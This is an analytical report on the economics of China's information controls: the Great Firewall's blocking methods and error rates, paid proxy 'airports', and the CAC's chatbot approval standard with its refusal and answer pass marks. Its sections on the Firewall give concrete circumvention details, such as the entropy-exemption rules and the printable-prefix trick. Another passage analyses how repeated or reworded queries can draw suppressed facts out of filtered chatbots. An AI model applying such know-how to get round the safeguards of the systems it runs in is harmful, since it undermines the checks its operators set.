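# Language models and the economics of authoritarian information control

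## How states control information and what it costs

Information control is everything a state does to shape what people can find, say and believe, including censorship and propaganda. China runs the most elaborate such system on the internet. For most of the system's history, equipment at the border blocked foreign websites and domestic companies deleted users' posts. Since 2023, the Chinese government has also required companies to get approval before offering the public a chatbot, a program that answers questions using a large language model. A language model is a statistical system that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue a passage. Because it composes each answer afresh, controlling it takes different methods from blocking a page, with different costs.

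A person in China who wants to know what happened on 4 June 1989, when the army killed pro-democracy protesters in Beijing, around Tiananmen Square, could try a foreign news site, a domestic search engine or an approved chatbot. The Great Firewall, which filters traffic at the national border, blocks most well-known foreign news sites, so the person needs a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic to get it past the filter. A domestic search engine is easier to reach, but for sensitive combinations of words it returns nothing, or only sources approved in advance. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked five Chinese chatbot services "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" for their paper *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). When the question was in Chinese, four of the services (DeepSeek, Qwen, Doubao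 and Kimi) blocked it before producing any part of an answer.

The fact is still out there for someone determined enough. What the state has changed is the price of getting it.

### Fear, friction and flooding

The best-known account of that price is the political scientist Margaret Roberts's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), which divides the Chinese state's methods into fear, friction and flooding. Fear is the threat of punishment, which leads people to censor themselves. Friction, such as the Firewall, deleted posts and blocked keywords, makes information slower or more expensive to reach, but not impossible. Flooding fills the media with distracting material, which makes it harder for readers to pick out what matters. Roberts and two co-authors estimated that government workers post about 448 million distracting messages a year on Chinese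 social media.

States use fear mostly against journalists, activists and people with large followings. Ordinary users face friction and flooding, which Roberts calls a tax on information: anyone willing to spend the time or money can get the information, but most people don't. In the surveys Roberts cites, only 3 to 5 percent of urban residents reported using a VPN, and half of urban internet users did not know the Firewall existed. Many of those who knew they could get around it but didn't said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too bothersome. Very few mentioned fear.

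Censorship can succeed even when it is easy to evade, which is the main argument of Roberts's book *Censored* (2018). A government that worries about mass opinion only has to keep a fact from enough people, and a small obstacle will do that while demand for the information is weak. Such obstacles also burden poorer people more. VPN users in China are richer, younger and better educated than other people, and were already more interested in politics.

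Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested how weak demand is by making access nearly free. According to their 2018 draft, they recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group free tools for bypassing the Firewall for 18 months. Nearly half never used the tools, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to visit Western news outlets for four months, and these students kept reading after the encouragement stopped. By the end, about 23 percent of these newly exposed students were paying for access themselves. They had apparently underestimated the value of what they were missing. Beijing students are hardly typical of the country, but they are probably more curious about foreign news than most people, so their indifference is stronger evidence that demand is weak.

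Friction works best on people who don't notice it, or who never had the habit it interrupts. When the government suddenly blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, people who were used to the app got VPNs, by Roberts's estimate in the millions, and then used them to reach Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia as well. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) conclude in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* that a new block can widen access for a substantial part of the population. Crises have a similar effect. VPN use rose in the days after the Tianjin explosion of 2015.

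### Companies as censors

Under delegated enforcement, the Chinese state makes private companies do most of the censoring inside its border, at their own expense, and punishes those that fail. *Service-Level Censorship*, the second part of Batke and Edelson's long study of Chinese internet controls, explains why the government seldom gives companies a list of forbidden words. A list would excuse any company that let through something missing from it. Without one, a company that is unsure where the limit lies deletes whatever comes near it. Companies also have a reason to delete too little, because lively arguments keep users on the platform. Batke and Edelson cite research on internal logs from the microblog service Weibo that found the company disobeying directives for that reason. The state therefore checks whether companies comply. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC),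 the regulator that now approves chatbots, hired a research institute to build a system that would post illicit material on commercial platforms and see how they responded.

On 1 January 2026, China raised the penalties for companies that fail to stop or delete illegal content. An ordinary violation now carries a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026). If the consequences are "particularly serious", which the law does not define, the company can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and the responsible staff up to 1 million yuan each, and the authorities can close the business. A company the size of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and Doubao, could easily pay the fine, so closure is the more serious threat.

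Companies respond by hiring censors. Batke and Edelson report that ByteDance had more than 3,000 in one city in 2019, and that employers overall posted about 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship work between 2015 and 2022. A worker at a major search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that front-line reviewers there check more than 10,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves less than three seconds per item. Open Technology Fund's *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025) adds that companies have moved the work to poorer inland provinces and pay less for it than for jobs at a similar level, so the reviewers bear part of the cost.

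Ryan Fedasiuk of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used 85 local budget documents to estimate that Chinese government and Party offices could spend $6.6 billion on internet censorship in 2020. The estimate is rough because about 60 percent of it comes from multiplying average county budgets by 3,000 counties, one of the two budget lines covers police computing in general, and the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes no budget. It also leaves out what the platforms spend.

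China applied this arrangement to chatbots with little change. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe the same division of labor, in which developers restrict what their models produce and the CAC audits the developers and can fine them or shut them down.

Censorship also deprives a ruler of honest information. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, argues from a formal model that an authoritarian government can gain by letting journalists expose corrupt local officials, whom it can't watch closely itself. But citizens may learn from the same reports how widespread discontent is, and revolt together. In an early draft, *Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (2009), the government therefore caps bad news at, say, reports from 10 percent of communities. If 8 percent are badly off, the press reports every case.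 If 30 percent are, reporting stops at 10 percent, and neither readers nor the government can tell a middling year from a terrible one. The government also doesn't learn which communities make up the unreported two-thirds. The scheme only works if reporting stays local, since free criticism of national politics would reveal the true state of things. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, found a compatible pattern in millions of social media posts. Some gaps in Chinese censorship may therefore be there because they serve the government, rather than because censors failed to close them.

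### How a chatbot answers, and where a fact can drop out

A chatbot's answers depend on how it was trained, which happens in two stages. In pre-training, developers have the model predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. The model learns most of its facts at this stage. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of instructions and suitable replies. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers, to shape its tone and teach it what to refuse.

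The remaining steps happen each time a user types a question. Ablove and colleagues worked out their order by decrypting the traffic between the five services and a browser. First, an input filter, which is a program separate from the model, may reject the question. If the question passes, the service may search the web and fetch pages. The model then writes its answer a few words at a time, using its parameters and any fetched pages. An output filter checks the text as it appears and can cut it off or remove it from the screen.

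A fact can drop out of this process at four points.

Censored information may be absent from a model's training data. Pan and Xu point out that the Chinese-language web contains little about protests and other collective action after decades of censorship, so a model trained on it has gaps that its developer did not put there. Removing information deliberately is harder. Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to exclude all objectionable material at the scale on which developers train, and a model can in any case produce forbidden content by making things up. Both observations can be true if censorship makes a fact rare in the data without eliminating it.

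A model may also have learned a fact but leave it out of its answers because post-training taught it to. It then refuses to answer or replaces the sensitive part, often with official wording. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Across 99 heavily censored topics, the reasoning nearly always contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer did. A raw count exaggerates the gap wherever the reasoning is longer than the answer, but it shows that the material was in the model.

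A third possibility is that the service never retrieves the page. A model whose parameters lack the relevant information could still answer correctly if the search step supplied a good source. Whoever decides which sites the search covers, or whether the service searches at all, can prevent this without changing the model.

Finally, a filter may keep the fact from being shown by rejecting the question or deleting the answer. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen, a chatbot from the e-commerce company Alibaba, "Who is the leader of China?" The network traffic contained a correct, respectful answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a warning about inappropriate content.

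It is hard for users to tell whether a false answer results from information controls or from a model having too little data. When Pan and Xu asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, one Chinese model produced an answer describing him as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Pan and Xu allow for either explanation. In both cases the user receives a reply, which they argue makes the suppression less obvious than a blocked page would.

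### Counting the costs

This report compares these different controls using its own accounting scheme, which none of the scholars named above uses in this form. The scheme separates each control's fixed cost, F, from its cost per query, v, so handling N queries costs F + vN in total and F/N + v per query on average. It also records who pays. The entries in the table are expectations, not measurements.

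| Control | Fixed cost | Cost per query | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border blocking | Equipment and upkeep | Very small | State; users who buy a VPN |
| Human review | Recruitment and training | Wages for each item | Firm |
| Training-data vetting | Checking sources before training | None | Firm |
| Post-training | Writing examples, training, testing | Close to none | Firm |
| Retrieval control | Keeping lists of sites | Small | Firm |
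| Input and output filters | Building and updating the filter | Small, plus some delay | Firm; user, in waiting time |

The cost of human review rises with the number of items reviewed, while the cost of post-training a model to refuse a question stays the same whether a thousand people ask it or a hundred million. But the training has to be repeated for each new model and each change in what the government wants hidden. In *The Future of the Locknet*, Batke and Edelson expect language models to make it much cheaper for platforms to review users' posts, but they also note that chatbots produce new text that someone has to censor.

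Censorship errors also do harm. Overblocking, which stops content the rules allow, harms users and the firm, whose product becomes less useful. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Underblocking, which lets through content the rules forbid, harms the firm if the regulator notices and the state if the public does.

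A person searches for a fact only if pB is greater than C, where B is what the fact seems to be worth to them, p is the chance of finding it, and C is the time, money and risk the search takes. A fact is discoverable here when ordinary people will accept C to find it. Friction raises C, and flooding lowers p. Chen and Yang's study shows how much depends on B. Most of the students still didn't look when C was near zero, and a few months of reading changed their estimate of what looking was worth. A smooth but incomplete answer from a chatbot could also lower B, since someone who believes the question is settled has no reason to keep looking.

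People can also ask again. If each attempt independently has a chance q of bringing out the fact, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^k. A control that holds 95 percent of the time (q = 0.05) has a 64 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts, and that chance passes 95 percent at 59 attempts. If every attempt costs the same amount a, another one is worth making as long as the expected benefit qB exceeds a, however many have already failed.

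That result depends on two assumptions. The first is that each attempt is independent of the others. The input filters that Ablove and colleagues tested blocked the same questions every time, so against such a filter only a differently worded question counts as a new attempt. Repetition may also become riskier if a service suspends users who keep asking. The second assumption is that the person recognizes the right answer when it appears. A researcher with a list of known facts can do this easily, but someone who is asking about June 1989 for the first time and gets three different replies may not know which to believe.

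## The Great Firewall

The Great Firewall refers to both the filtering equipment in China's networks, most of it at or near the national border, and the agencies and contractors that run it. When someone in China opens a foreign website, the Firewall can stop the request at several points, and each method examines a different part of the request. Engineers added the methods one by one as web traffic changed and people found ways around the older ones.

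### How the Firewall stops a request

To open a website, a browser first asks the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, for the numerical address behind the site's name. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when that name is on China's blocklist. For this task the Firewall's equipment sits beside the line, where it can copy traffic and add to it but can't remove anything. It sends back a forged answer with a wrong address. The Firewall is usually closer to the user than the source of the true answer, so the forgery arrives first and the computer accepts it. Some other governments redirect users to a page announcing the block. China's forgeries instead contain working addresses that belong to companies such as Facebook, Dropbox and Twitter, so the user gets an unrelated error that could just as well be a technical fault.

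Someone who already has a site's correct IP address can skip the DNS lookup, but the Firewall can still block that address or inspect the connection. Because the web of the 2000s was mostly unencrypted, routers could search both page requests and the pages themselves for blacklisted words. When they found one, they sent both computers a reset, a message that normally means the other side has closed the connection. *ConceptDoppler* (Crandall, Zinn and colleagues, 2007) found that, on the route it tested, the two computers then couldn't communicate for 90 seconds. Keyword filtering was fairly precise, since it could block one page of a site while the rest still worked.

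Encryption made the Firewall's filtering less precise. HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, hides the text of a page and its exact address. But when a browser opens an encrypted connection, it first sends the name of the site in a field called the server name indication (SNI), which has usually been unencrypted. Ablove and colleagues recount that the Firewall extended its filtering to this field as HTTPS spread. The field identifies the site but not the page, so the censor has to block all of Wikipedia or none of it. A company running a chatbot doesn't face that choice, because it holds every question and answer in readable form.

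Circumvention tools hide the site's name as well. They encrypt all of a user's traffic and send it to a proxy, a server abroad that fetches pages for the user. Shadowsocks, one of the most popular in China, encrypts its traffic from the first byte, which leaves no header for a filter to recognize. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) reports that from 2019 the Firewall picked out suspicious connections and then contacted the servers to test whether they behaved like proxies. Developers redesigned their servers so that these tests would not identify them. In November 2021, during the week of a Communist Party plenum, the Firewall began blocking this traffic based on its appearance alone.

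The new system exempts traffic that looks ordinary and treats the rest as suspect, instead of defining what a proxy looks like. Wu and colleagues worked out the rules by sending made-up data from rented servers in China to servers in the United States. Encrypted data looks random, so about half its bits are ones, or four in each eight-bit byte. The Firewall exempts a connection if the first packet averages 3.4 ones per byte or fewer, or 4.6 or more. It also exempts a connection if that packet begins with six printable characters (English letters, digits and punctuation, but not Chinese characters), is more than half printable, or contains more than 20 printable characters in a row. Anything that starts like an ordinary web connection is exempt too. If a packet meets none of these conditions, the Firewall may drop everything the user sends to the same port of that server for the next two or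 three minutes.

### Accidental misses and mistaken blocks

In February 2007, Crandall and colleagues spent 72 hours sending the word "FALUN" to Yahoo's Chinese website from outside the country. The word refers to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, and the firewall normally reset any connection that contained it. At some times of day, possibly when the network was busy, more than a quarter of the forbidden requests got through. In a wider test, about 28.3 percent of the Chinese addresses they contacted lay on routes with no keyword filtering. One company, ChinaNET, did 83.3 percent of the filtering they observed.

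These figures cover routes into China from one starting point nearly 20 years ago, so they don't measure how likely a Chinese user was to get through then, or is now. Findings also differ on where the filtering happened. Crandall and colleagues placed only about a quarter of it at the international gateway, while a 2011 study cited by Ablove and colleagues found most of it at the border. The system may have changed between the two studies.

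Crandall and colleagues concluded that the Firewall was more a panopticon than a firewall. In a panopticon, a type of prison, inmates behave because a guard might be watching. Such a system can miss a lot and still work if people know about it and censor themselves. That fits badly with the surveys Roberts cites, in which half of urban internet users didn't know the Firewall existed. Crandall and colleagues argue more convincingly that a single breach defeats the purpose of a true firewall, whereas a person living under this one would have to get past it almost every time. People who just want to use a website will tire of a connection that keeps dropping, even if they don't know why it does.

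DNS blocking makes errors of a different kind. Hoang and colleagues sent lookups from the United States to two machines in China that they had set up to give no answers, so any reply had to come from the Firewall. Between April and December 2020, they tested 534 million domain names and found that 311,000 drew forged answers. They tested each name at least three times a day, partly because the Firewall sometimes fails under heavy load.

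They then added random letters before and after the censored names to find out which part triggered the block. Most rules covered only a domain and its subdomains, but more than 13,000 also blocked unrelated names that contained the same string of letters. The Firewall blocks mentorproject.org, for example, because the name contains torproject.org, the address of the anonymity network Tor. About 41,000 of the 311,000 censored names were blocked by accident in this way, 15,000 of them by three rules (for 919.com, jetos.com and 33a.com).

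Thirteen percent of the blocked names were mistakes, but those mistakes amount to only about one in 13,000 of all the names tested, and few people in China are likely to miss any particular one. Even among the domains that the rules target, just 1.3 percent rank among the 100,000 most popular on the web. The censor can easily tolerate this error rate, while the owner of a wrongly blocked site such as mentorproject.org bears the loss and has nobody to complain to.

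The list also lags behind events. Hoang and colleagues first tested ccpcoronavirus.com in April 2020, and the Firewall didn't block it until July. Another pandemic site, covidhaber.net, stayed accessible until September. The researchers take the uneven delays as a sign that both people and software maintain the list.

Hoang and colleagues' count of 311,000 censored domains is probably too low for the Firewall as a whole. The developers of GFWeb, a newer measurement system, warn in an article for USENIX, a computing association, that tests can miss significant parts of the Firewall if they use a single protocol or rely on it reacting to traffic in both directions. Hoang and colleagues' DNS study did both. DNS blocking may also vary across the country. *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) cites work from 2012 that found regional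 differences, although Hoang and colleagues got the same list of domains over two separate network paths.

### Blocking one connection in four

The Firewall is also designed to let some suspicious traffic through. When Wu and colleagues repeatedly sent the same suspicious data to the same server, the connection succeeded a few times and then failed. They tested millions of addresses, with up to 25 attempts each, and about 109,000 became unreachable. The number of successes before the first failure followed a geometric distribution, as expected if every attempt had the same independent 26.3 percent chance of failing.

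The filter lets through about three in four suspicious connections, but repeated connections make a block likely. At the measured rate, each connection has a 26.3 percent chance of triggering a block, so the chance that a proxy server avoids a block over ten connections from the same user is 0.737^10, or a little under 5 percent. Loading an ordinary web page can take more than ten connections.

Most of the disruption comes from the block that a connection can trigger. If a user's software opens one connection per second, about the fourth attempt on average triggers a block, and nothing gets through for the next three minutes. The software therefore works for about four seconds out of every 184, or roughly 2 percent of the time.

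Repetition works against a proxy user, who needs the proxy to work nearly every time, but it helps someone extracting a fact from a chatbot, who has to succeed only once. A censor can therefore tolerate a high miss rate against proxies, though the same rate would be ruinous if each miss released a secret for good.

One reason Wu and colleagues suggest for blocking at random is that it saves computing power, since the Firewall can inspect a quarter of the connections instead of all of them. Its equipment does seem to have limited capacity. When the researchers triggered blocks on 500 ports of one server at once, about 40 percent of the blocks lasted only 10 seconds instead of the usual 180.

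The other reason is the harm to legitimate traffic. Wu and colleagues applied the rules they had inferred to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado, where they expected almost nobody to be using circumvention tools. The rules would have blocked about 0.6 percent of them. Because proxy traffic is rare, even that rate could mean that most blocked connections are legitimate. If, for illustration, one in every 1,000 connections leaving China belonged to a circumvention tool, then out of a million connections the rules would block at most 1,000 from such tools and about 6,000 others, so at least six out of seven blocked connections would be legitimate.

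Random sampling doesn't improve that ratio, because it spares proxies and innocent connections in the same proportion. It does reduce the total damage, especially for software that only occasionally makes an odd-looking connection. A program that makes them constantly is about as likely to be blocked as a proxy. At the university, 479,000 of the connections that the rules would have blocked began with the same unidentified six-byte sequence.

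The censor improves the ratio by targeting only some ranges of addresses. Of the 5.5 million addresses with clear results, 98 percent were unaffected however often Wu and colleagues tried them. The affected ones belonged to companies that rent out servers, such as Digital Ocean, Linode and Alibaba's American branch, where people set up proxies. Akamai and Cloudflare, the big content networks that deliver pages for a large share of the world's websites, were largely untouched. The censor misses any proxy outside the chosen ranges but leaves most foreign business alone.

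Crude rules are also easy to evade once people work them out. In January 2022 several developers changed their tools so that each connection began with six printable characters or with the opening bytes of an ordinary web connection. This required only small changes to users' software and none to the servers. The trick still worked in February 2023, although Wu and colleagues point out that the Firewall could defeat it fairly easily, for example by skipping the first few bytes.

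### What the leaked files add

All of these studies infer the Firewall's rules from the outside. On 11 September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of internal files from two of the Firewall's developers appeared online. Mingshi Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* identifies them as Geedge Networks, a company, and MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that supplied much of Geedge's staff. Geedge's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall. The company has worked for the governments of Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, and has exported its technology to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

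The provincial contracts are for systems separate from the national firewall, according to Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*. A person in Fujian may therefore face a second filter that someone in another province doesn't, and researchers testing from rented servers in Beijing might not detect it.

Geedge's main product is a device that telecom operators install in their networks to scan, filter or block traffic. The Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes software on top of it that lets security agencies look up VPN users and write new blocking rules from the results. People who use a VPN therefore risk being entered in a police database, which could have much more serious consequences than a dropped connection.

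The security company DomainTools, in *Inside the Great Firewall Part 1*, reports that leaked logs show moments when the filtering failed and cross-border routes that let traffic through, much as Crandall and colleagues had found in 2007. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6.9 million domain names from the leaked files and compared them with the two lists that researchers most often use to test for censorship. One of these lists, Tranco, ranks websites by popularity, and Hoang and colleagues had found that it contained only 13.3 percent of the domains that the DNS rules target. Studies that rely on a popularity ranking are likely to detect the blocking of famous sites but miss most of the rest.

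The leak also includes source code. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) is the first published analysis of the code of a core component in a national censorship system. Outsiders, including the people who write circumvention tools, can now read some of the rules that they previously had to reconstruct from thousands of failed connections.

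### The price of getting around it

Getting past the Firewall costs little. The most popular ready-made method in China is the "airport", an underground proxy service that sells monthly data plans like a phone company. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu et al., 2026) surveyed 1,667 people who regularly bypass the Firewall and found that 55 percent used airports. Those who used nothing else paid a median of $2.80 a month, compared with $4.60 for people who ran their own proxies. The survey recruited through channels popular with circumvention enthusiasts, so its respondents are probably more skilled than most people who get around the Firewall.

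For that money, airport users may get a better connection than people who obey the law. In April 2025, Habib and colleagues downloaded a file from a foreign network every hour, both directly from China and through 35 airports. The median speed was 64 megabits per second on the direct connection and 132 through an airport. In the slowest hour of the day, the speeds were 7 and 72. Airport users connect to a server inside China, which passes their traffic to a second server abroad. Operators say they link the two servers with leased private lines that avoid the congestion at the border, although Habib and colleagues couldn't confirm this.

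Users also face difficulties that are harder to put in dollars. Airports advertise mostly on Telegram, which the Firewall blocks, and 17 respondents complained that they had to bypass the Firewall before they could buy a subscription. Configuring the software takes skill. The authorities regularly shut services down, and some operators vanish with their customers' annual fees, so cautious users pay for a second subscription as a backup. Most airports take payment through Alipay or WeChat Pay, which can identify the buyer. Well-known foreign tools are a poor alternative. Habib and colleagues tried eight from Beijing, and five didn't work at all, including NordVPN, ExpressVPN and Proton VPN.

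Paying doesn't guarantee an uncensored connection. Habib and colleagues tested 15 of the paid services known as airports against 368 websites they thought likely to be blocked, and 13 of the services blocked at least one. Twelve blocked Falun Gong sites and nine blocked news outlets, among them Radio Free Asia and, in one case, the *New York Times*. Some operators appear to do this out of patriotism, while others may hope the police will leave them alone if they block the most sensitive material. Nobody formally delegated this censorship to them, and the state pays nothing for it.

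The price of bypassing the Firewall, $34 a year, can't explain why most people in China don't do it. Students in Chen and Yang's study mostly ignored foreign news even when access was free. Those who began reading it after some encouragement changed their beliefs and political attitudes, but told other people little of what they had learned. A censor could therefore tolerate a fair number of individuals reading foreign news.

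Habib and colleagues conclude that a leading use of airports is everyday access to services such as Netflix and ChatGPT, and that reaching political content may be a side effect. That side effect can matter. After China blocked Instagram in 2014, Hobbs and Roberts found that many new VPN users who had previously shown no interest in politics began reading blocked political pages on Wikipedia and following Chinese activists on Twitter.

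### Who pays

The state pays for the equipment and the people who develop it, but nobody outside the government knows how much. According to the leaked files, MESA's contracts were worth more than 35 million in 2016, presumably in yuan, which would be about $5 million. That is one laboratory's income for one year, excluding the hardware, the provincial systems and the telecom operators' costs. Export sales help spread the cost of development over more customers. Inspecting each connection costs very little, but a country has so many connections that checking only a quarter of them may save enough to be worthwhile.

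Because of the Great Firewall, users spend money on subscriptions, lose time and take risks. This includes people who never look for anything political, since slow foreign connections affect everyone.

Businesses can lose connections because a domain name contains a forbidden string or their software's traffic looks too random. Firms that depend on fast links abroad can lease private lines from China's state-owned telecom companies, so part of what they spend to avoid the congestion goes back to the state. The firewall also affects people outside China. Hoang and colleagues found forged answers for 77,000 censored domains in the records of public DNS services used worldwide, such as Google's and Cloudflare's. Companies whose addresses appear in the forged answers also receive visitors looking for other websites. Neither Hoang and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues put a monetary value on these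 effects.

In 2007, Crandall and colleagues already treated censorship as an economic activity. Blocking a whole site or service reduces the internet's value to the country and annoys the people who used it, and they saw keyword filtering as a way to limit both effects. *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025) makes a similar comparison of current methods. It rates outright blocking and deletion as easy to notice, medium to high in cost and severe in collateral damage. It rates subtler methods, including AI models whose answers follow a government's line, as less costly, less damaging and harder to detect. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, but the market for "airports", the paid proxy services used to get around the firewall, gives some reason to take them seriously. People buy airports partly to reach ChatGPT. If a domestic chatbot is good enough for their homework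 and code, they have one less reason to pay for a connection that also gives them access to the foreign press.

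## China's approval standard for chatbots

A Chinese chatbot can replace ChatGPT only after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approves it for the market. The legal basis is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the national image or undermines social stability. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy. Article 17 applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which could describe almost any public chatbot. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

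The Measures don't apply to an organization that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. Under these rules, a laboratory can build and study an uncensored model, and it has to censor the model only if it offers it to the public there.

### Filing with the regulator

The official "filing" process for chatbots works much like licensing. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* described CAC officials putting batches of questions to companies' models. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed at first, for unclear reasons, and passed on the second attempt after a process lasting months.

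A provider must file its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model only has to register the app locally.

*Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports that the list of filed services grew from 64 at the end of 2023 to 302 a year later. It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In the latest count, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 apps and functions had registered by 31 October 2026, according to a November notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC published no figure for refused or abandoned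 applications, so the counts can't show how hard the process is to pass.

*人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, records that separate measures for chatbots that imitate human companions came into force in July 2026. In the same month, the CAC published a draft revision of its general rules for internet services. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) summarizes the draft's new section on AI, which would require labels on AI-generated content and ban using algorithms to disrupt public opinion online or evade supervision. The Interim Measures remain the basis for filing.

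### The national standard

Article 4 is too general to test a model against. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) translates it into English. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, so companies can in principle ignore it. But its drafters wrote it to support filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would have to satisfy the CAC in some other way.

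The organizations that drafted the standard included Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud businesses, Baidu, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies therefore helped write the standard they are tested against, which may be one reason its pass marks are achievable.

Most of the numbers that define those pass marks are in Appendix B, which is labelled "for reference". The table separates them from the requirements in the main text.

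| What an assessor checks | Pass mark | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample from each data source | At most 5 percent illegal or unhealthy | Requirement |
| At least 4,000 training items of each type (text, images and so on), by hand | At least 96 percent clean | Guidance |
| At least 10 percent of the training data, by software | At least 98 percent clean | Guidance |
| The model's answers to test questions | At least 90 percent free of all listed risks | Requirement |
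| At least 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 95 percent refused | Guidance |
| At least 300 questions the model should answer | At most 5 percent refused | Guidance |

The 31 risks listed in Appendix A go well beyond politics. Eight concern socialist values, including subversion, harm to the national image, violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance. CSET nevertheless judged that a 2024 draft of the standard was aimed primarily at content the Communist Party finds objectionable, which it took to include pornography and defamation as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

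### Vetting the training data

A developer first vets its data sources, which can be domain names, data suppliers or open datasets. Before collecting anything from a source, the developer checks a random sample, and if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use that source. The developer then repeats the check on what it has collected. "Illegal and unhealthy" mainly means any of the first 29 risks, which cover pirated novels as well as political dissent.

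Like the Great Firewall when traffic is encrypted, this rule accepts or rejects whole sites. If 6 percent of a newspaper's articles are forbidden, the rule excludes all of them. The rule also depends on the share of forbidden material in a source, not the amount. Suppose a human rights group's site has 1,000 pages, 600 of them forbidden, and a general encyclopedia has a million pages, 10,000 of them forbidden. The rule excludes the human rights site, at 60 percent, but easily allows the encyclopedia, at 1 percent, although the encyclopedia contains more than 16 times as much forbidden material.

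Developers therefore also have to filter everything they keep, using methods such as keywords, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and manual spot checks. Appendix B recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week. The list needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist values and at least 100 for each form of discrimination.

Under the 96 percent mark, a training set of one billion documents can pass the hand check with 40 million documents that a human reader would flag. The software check appears stricter, since it allows only 20 million, but that limit covers only the documents the software detects. If the software misses half of what a human reader would flag, the two checks allow the same number of bad documents. The sample size matters much less, because with 4,000 items, a training set in which 4.5 percent of documents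 are bad would pass the hand check only about 7 percent of the time, and one with 5 percent would almost never pass.

Those 40 million documents would be spread over 29 kinds of risk, and many would have nothing to do with politics. A keyword list catches a page that names a banned event, but is more likely to miss an allusion, a deliberate misspelling or a language it covers badly. Still, if just one in 10,000 of the 40 million mentioned the killings of June 1989, the model would train on 4,000 documents that did. This fits Ablove and colleagues' view that excluding everything objectionable is effectively impossible. The standard seems to allow for this, since its pass mark is below 100 percent.

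Foreign data is allowed. A developer that uses it must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, and the standard gives no ratio.

### What a model must refuse, and what it must answer

At least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The standard defines these answers as the model's own output, before any further processing. A developer therefore can't meet the requirement by putting an output filter on an uncensored model, and has to do part of the censoring in post-training. Appendix B recommends at least 2,000 test questions covering every risk, from which an assessor draws at least 1,000 for each check.

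A model must also refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and it must answer all others. Appendix B calls for two more question sets based on this rule, each with at least 500 questions. One contains questions the model should refuse. The other contains questions it should answer, and must cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. Developers should update all the question sets at least once a month.

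Censoring companies usually have an incentive to delete too much when in doubt, and the second set changes that. A chatbot that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail the approval test for overblocking, but an answer that harms the national image would also count against it. The easiest way to meet both demands is to answer in official wording, so the standard probably encourages reframing over refusal. This is an inference from the incentives, as no clause requires official wording.

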